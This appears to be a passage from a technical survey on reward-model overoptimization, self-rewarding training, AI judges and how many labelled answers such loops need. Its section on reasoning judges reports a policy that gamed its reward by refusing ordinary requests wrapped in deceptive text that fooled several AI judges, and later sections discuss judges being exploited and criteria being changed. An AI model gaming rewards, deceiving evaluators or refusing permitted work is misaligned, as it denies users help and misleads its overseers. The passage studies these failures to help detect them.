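Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements of this problem. Human labels were too expensive for the number of tests they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then trained policies against the smaller models and tracked how the large one scored the policies' answers.

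The large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, a simple formula fitted the large model's score well:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants ($\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty). The score peaks at $\ln d=\alpha/\beta-1$, where the slope is zero. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.2$, for example, the score peaks at 0.90 when the KL divergence is 20. The score returns to its starting level at a divergence of 148, and further training makes the policy worse than when it started.

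More comparisons and larger reward models reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the true score at a given distance from the starting model, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The number of comparisons also limits how far it is worth optimising. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified model in which the true quality of answers follows a bell curve:

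$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

In this formula, $\sigma$ is the spread in quality, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. With $p=0.01$, the gain is at most $2.5\sigma$ for 1,000 comparisons and $3.9\sigma$ for 100,000, so a hundred times as much data raises the limit by only 58%. In experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth and up to 300,000 comparisons, a formula of this form explained 97–99% of the variation in the true score.

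The proof assumes that the starting policy has no information about which answers are better. Under this assumption, the limit is zero when there are no comparisons. A language model usually has some of this information, and self-reward works by using it. The result therefore does not rule out self-reward, and describes only what outside comparisons can add to a model that starts without this information.

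Gao and colleagues also calculated the benefit of collecting fresh human labels during training. If $k$ reward models, each trained on new labels, cover equal parts of the distance, the formula becomes

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d+\beta\ln k)$$

In the example above, two rounds of labels instead of one would raise the score from 0.90 to 1.52 at the same total distance. This result comes from a calculation rather than an experiment, and it assumes that each new reward model is as accurate on the policy's current answers as the first was on the original ones. A self-judge also relabels answers every round, but its labels contain no new outside information, so there is no reason to expect the same benefit.

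### Judges trained by a stronger judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more capable judge is harder to exploit. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as a stand-in for a reliable judge. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to reproduce its scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers used them to train three policies for up to 1,200 steps, then had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' answers.

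The table shows how well several judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers (100 is perfect agreement) and how gpt-oss-120b rated the policies trained with each judge.

| Judge used in training | Agreement before policy training | Policy's rating from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, immediate score with criteria from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
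| 8B, reasoning learned without examples from gpt-oss-120b | 86.0 | Stayed low |
| 4B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b's own | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b's own | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

Judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b on fixed answers poorly predicted training results. The 4B reasoning judge agreed with it slightly less often than the 14B judge did, yet the policies trained with the 4B judge earned far higher ratings. All the judges that scored without reasoning first led to reward hacking. Larger ones delayed the hacking and raised the peak rating, and adding a KL penalty did not prevent the hacking.

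The high ratings under the reasoning judges overstated the quality of the answers. A Llama 3.1 8B policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests and to surround the refusal with false text that made it look appropriate. It did this in all 100 examples the researchers inspected. Changing gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target this behaviour did not help it detect the deception.

The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's answers to a baseline model's about 90% of the time, which placed the policy above Gemini 2.5. Another AI judge may therefore not be a neutral evaluator for comparing self-reward with outside reward, even if neither run used it in training.

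Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that a separate, frozen and fairly accurate judge can fail completely. Such a judge may still improve a policy early in training, as most of the judges that scored immediately did. The researchers did not test a self-judge, so the experiment doesn't show whether self-reward would have done better.

### Human and AI feedback

Replacing human annotators with an AI model is a much older idea than training a policy on its own votes. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) found that AI and human feedback gave comparable results for summaries and for helpful and harmless dialogue. AI feedback still beat ordinary imitation training when the labelling model was the same checkpoint as the initial policy. This setup is close to self-reward, except that the labelling model did not change with the policy. The result is early evidence that a judge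 can be useful without being stronger than the policy, although we can infer little from it about many rounds of training.

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy but fairly unbiased, and AI feedback as consistent but biased. As an invented example, suppose a developer has a fixed budget to spend on comparisons. A human comparison costs $1 and has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. An AI comparison costs one cent and has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, plus a constant bias of 0.1. The table gives the typical error of the average of the comparisons the developer buys.

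| Budget | Human comparisons | AI comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| $100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $1,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

AI feedback is much better value than human feedback at first, but adding more of it soon barely helps. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) found that synthetic preference data reached high win rates at a small fraction of the cost of human data, but the win rates stopped improving early, and human data had a higher ceiling. The study used fairly small models, and stronger generators or judges could raise the ceiling for synthetic data.

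The example understates the errors of human annotators, who also have systematic biases. If they reward agreement with the user, as some research on sycophancy suggests, more human labels won't remove that preference. The human column would then level off too, though perhaps with a different kind of mistake remaining.

Developers can also combine the two sources. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes theoretical work that uses a few good human labels to recover human preferences from many biased AI labels. The method in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives a group of AI judges similar human-labelled pairs as examples when they label a new pair. After each round, the researchers compare the results with a separate set of human labels.

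Comparing an AI judge's evaluations with human labels can correct a bias only if the labels reveal it. If the judge prefers long answers but the answers in the human-labelled pairs all have similar lengths, the comparison will not reveal that preference.

### A self-judge on an easily checked task

If checking an answer is much easier than finding it, a self-judge may be accurate enough without outside help. He et al. tested this with Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. For instance, to make 24 from 3, 5 and 9, a player has to find $3\times5+9$, but anyone can check that expression with two small calculations.

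Two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 4,000 puzzles. Each model wrote a solution and then judged whether it was correct. Both models reached higher accuracy on new puzzles with this judgment as the reward than with average log-probability, the confidence reward that had led to repetitive answers in the long runs.

The judge became less reliable around step 200, when its reward accuracy dropped. The researchers interpret this drop as the policy trying to exploit the judge. Accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, but that alone is weak evidence of reliability, because a judge that accepts every answer has a reward accuracy of 60% when 60% of answers are correct. The share of truly correct answers kept rising during training, which is better evidence.

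The starting model also mattered. A version of the 1.7B model that had already learned to follow instructions improved from above 60% to more than 80%. It worked with both grading instructions the researchers tried, while the base version worked with only one.

He and colleagues present this as an example of external reward because it relies on solutions being easier to check than to find. But in their experiment, the model being trained still judges the solutions, so the reward is a written self-judgment. Their argument that arithmetic checks stay reliable applies to a program that computes the expression, not necessarily to a model that reads it. A program could have checked these puzzles perfectly with almost no compute. The experiment is evidence that self-judgment can work when checking is easy, but it doesn't show how far this extends to advice or essays, where checking may be nearly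 as hard as writing.

### Outside evidence inside the loop

Some systems let the model generate its own tasks or judgments but take part of the reward from outside it. In Absolute Zero, one of the methods in the safety experiment by Liu, Fu and Ho, the model writes programs and questions about them, and an interpreter runs the programs to find the correct answers. A wrong answer therefore cannot earn a reward just because it is popular.

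DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematical proof-writing system released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, first trains a verifier on outside evidence. Experts graded proofs written by a model, and the verifier learned to predict their grades. Because the verifier could reach the right grade by inventing a fault, an additional check rewards it for describing real faults. The proof writer then trains on the verifier's grades and also earns reward for assessing its own proofs accurately.

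As a proof-writing model improves, its proofs become harder to grade. DeepSeekMath-V2 dealt with this by running its verifier many times on difficult proofs and retraining it on the combined results. In the last rounds, these automatic labels replaced the human ones. He and colleagues cite DeepSeekMath-V2 in support of self-verification, while noting that its implementation differs from theirs. Its verifier started with much more outside evidence than their Countdown judge. Once the expert grades stop, the verifier's accuracy depends on whether repeated checks catch its mistakes or make the same ones again.

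Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI also released in 2025, combines the two kinds of reward differently. For open-ended tasks such as writing, the model compares its own answers using written criteria. Throughout training, the developers update the model's judging with results from tasks that a program can check. These results provide outside evidence, but not about the open-ended tasks, where the model's judgments matter most.

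Much like the original self-rewarding loop, this design assumes that skill carries over from one task to another. That seems plausible for general abilities such as noticing a contradiction or checking whether an answer followed an instruction, but checkable tasks provide much less evidence about whether a story is moving or a piece of advice is wise. In their survey, Yang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators may adapt to each other while performance on independent criteria stagnates or declines. This could happen on the open-ended tasks even if the model does well on the checkable ones.

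### How many known answers a loop needs

*TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared different amounts of labelled data on one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives the model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Problems with known answers | Problems without | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0 | 19.0% |
| Majority vote | 0 | 45,000 | 38.2% |
| Known answers | 1,000 | 0 | 39.4% |
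| Known answers and votes | 1,000 | 3,000 | 39.2% |
| TraPO | 1,000 | 3,000 | 42.6% |
| Known answers | 4,000 | 0 | 43.1% |
| TraPO | 4,000 | 12,000 | 45.6% |
| Known answers | 45,000 | 0 | 45.5% |

Training on 1,000 problems with known answers improved mathematics performance slightly more than training on 45,000 problems scored by votes. The two methods performed about equally on three tests of other subjects. Adding 3,000 problems scored by ordinary votes to the 1,000 with known answers gave no further improvement.

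TraPO makes better use of the unlabelled problems by selecting which ones to train on. It first trains only on the labelled problems and records how often the model's answers match the answer key on each pass through the data. For each unlabelled problem, it records how often the model's answers match the majority answer. It then trains mainly on the unlabelled problems whose records are closest in shape to the average record for labelled problems, on the theory that the model is learning them in the same way.

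For example, suppose the average labelled problem goes from 20% to 40% and then 60%. An unlabelled problem that goes from 30% to 50% and then 80% has a similarity of 0.999, where 1 means an identical shape, while one that stays at 90% scores 0.926. The method would favour the first unlabelled problem because its majority is growing at the expected pace. But a wrong majority can grow at that pace too, so the similarity is only indirect evidence of a correct answer. It seemed informative in practice, as accuracy was over 40% higher on the most similar tenth of the problems than on the least similar tenth.

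The paper emphasises that TraPO matched full supervision with about 10% of the labels. This is less surprising given that training on 4,000 known answers alone produced 91% of the improvement that 45,000 did. TraPO added another 2.5 points. The paper also states that TraPO beat full supervision on all the benchmarks, but its results show TraPO behind on AIME 2024 and AMC and level on another. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improves even with random rewards, so it may need unusually few labels. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, unsupervised training collapsed within tens of steps while TraPO kept improving, which is better evidence that the labels made the training loop more stable.

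*When Self-Belief Misleads* approaches the problem from the other direction, by choosing which questions to label. It measures the value of a label by the distance between the advantages that GRPO would compute from the known answer and from the vote:

$$s=\lVert A_{\mathrm{true}}-A_{\mathrm{vote}}\rVert$$

In the earlier group of eight answers, five gave the same wrong answer, two were correct and one was wrong in another way. The distance between the advantages computed from the majority vote and the true advantages is 5.3. If none of the eight answers had been correct, the true advantages would all be zero and the distance would be only 2.8. A label is therefore most valuable when the model sometimes finds the correct answer but the majority vote marks it wrong, since a label can only cancel a bad update when the model never finds the correct answer.

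This distance can't be known until someone supplies the answer, so the paper's method, CARE, predicts it. One small classifier estimates whether a majority answer is correct. CARE keeps the majority answers that look most reliable, requests known answers for the doubtful questions with the largest predicted distance, and drops the rest. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests when 20% of the questions received known answers.

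| Training | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% known answers chosen at random, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| CARE with 20% known answers | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| Known answers for every question | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labelling a random fifth of the questions barely helped when votes supplied the rewards for the rest. Training on that fifth alone worked better. Even choosing which questions to label by true distance, which requires the full answer key, did worse than CARE on all three models, because the models were still trained on the remaining wrong votes. For a developer with few labels, how the unlabelled questions are handled therefore matters as much as which questions are labelled.

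On the 1.7B model, CARE matched full supervision with 40% of the labels and slightly exceeded it with 80%. *GeoMin* (2026) reports exceeding full supervision with 10% by comparing the model's internal features on correct and incorrect answers. These percentages depend on the model, the number of problems and the method, so none is a general minimum. They also come from reasoning tasks with exact answers. Labels for essays or advice are noisy human opinions, so the share needed could be much higher.

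The need for outside evidence probably also depends on how often the answers the model gives most are already right, since RLER, without any labels, did nearly as well as training on known answers in competition mathematics but stayed far behind in arithmetic.

### When an outside check reveals trouble

Outside evidence can also be useful without contributing to the reward. A developer can occasionally test the policy on problems with known answers and stop training when accuracy falls. This test reveals failures when it measures something that the reward doesn't. For example, a majority-vote reward gives the same score to a model that solves every problem and one that answers 1 to every problem, but a developer can distinguish them with a short answer key.

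A small labelled test is enough to detect a large drop in accuracy. Shafayat and colleagues used about 174 labelled problems to find the peak of their runs. At 50% accuracy, a test of that size has a standard error of 3.8 percentage points. It would easily detect a fall to 20% but could miss a decline of three points, so detecting slow damage requires a larger test.

Choosing when to stop training matters more for self-reward than for a frozen reward model. In the example based on Gao and colleagues' formula, the true score stays within about 6% of its peak while the KL divergence grows from 9 to 36, so stopping somewhat late lowers the score only slightly. Training on majority votes can collapse much more abruptly. A check every 100 steps would have caught the runs that failed after about 1,000 steps in time, but not those that failed within 20. If the developer saves the model at each check,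 they can still return to an earlier version when a check comes too late.

Outside checks fail when they share the reward's weakness. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, regular tests with gpt-oss-120b showed the policy steadily improving, and the researchers discovered the deception only by reading the policy's answers. For open-ended tasks, having people read a few dozen answers may reveal more than thousands of verdicts from another AI judge. But a quick reader may miss small factual errors that an answer key would catch.

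A check also can't detect changes in behaviour it doesn't cover. Measuring accuracy in mathematics would not have shown that small models were refusing fewer harmful requests, so a developer who cares about refusals has to test for them separately.

A check also gradually becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a developer tests 20 equally good checkpoints, each with an independent error of 3.8 points, and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will overstate the checkpoint's true accuracy by about seven points on average. The real effect is usually smaller because checkpoints tested on the same questions share some of their errors, but the final result should still come from questions that weren't used to choose the checkpoint.

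Pu and colleagues point out a further risk in systems that can revise their own evaluation criteria, which is that a score may rise only because the criteria have changed. An outside check can reveal this only if the system cannot change the check's questions, answers or scoring program.
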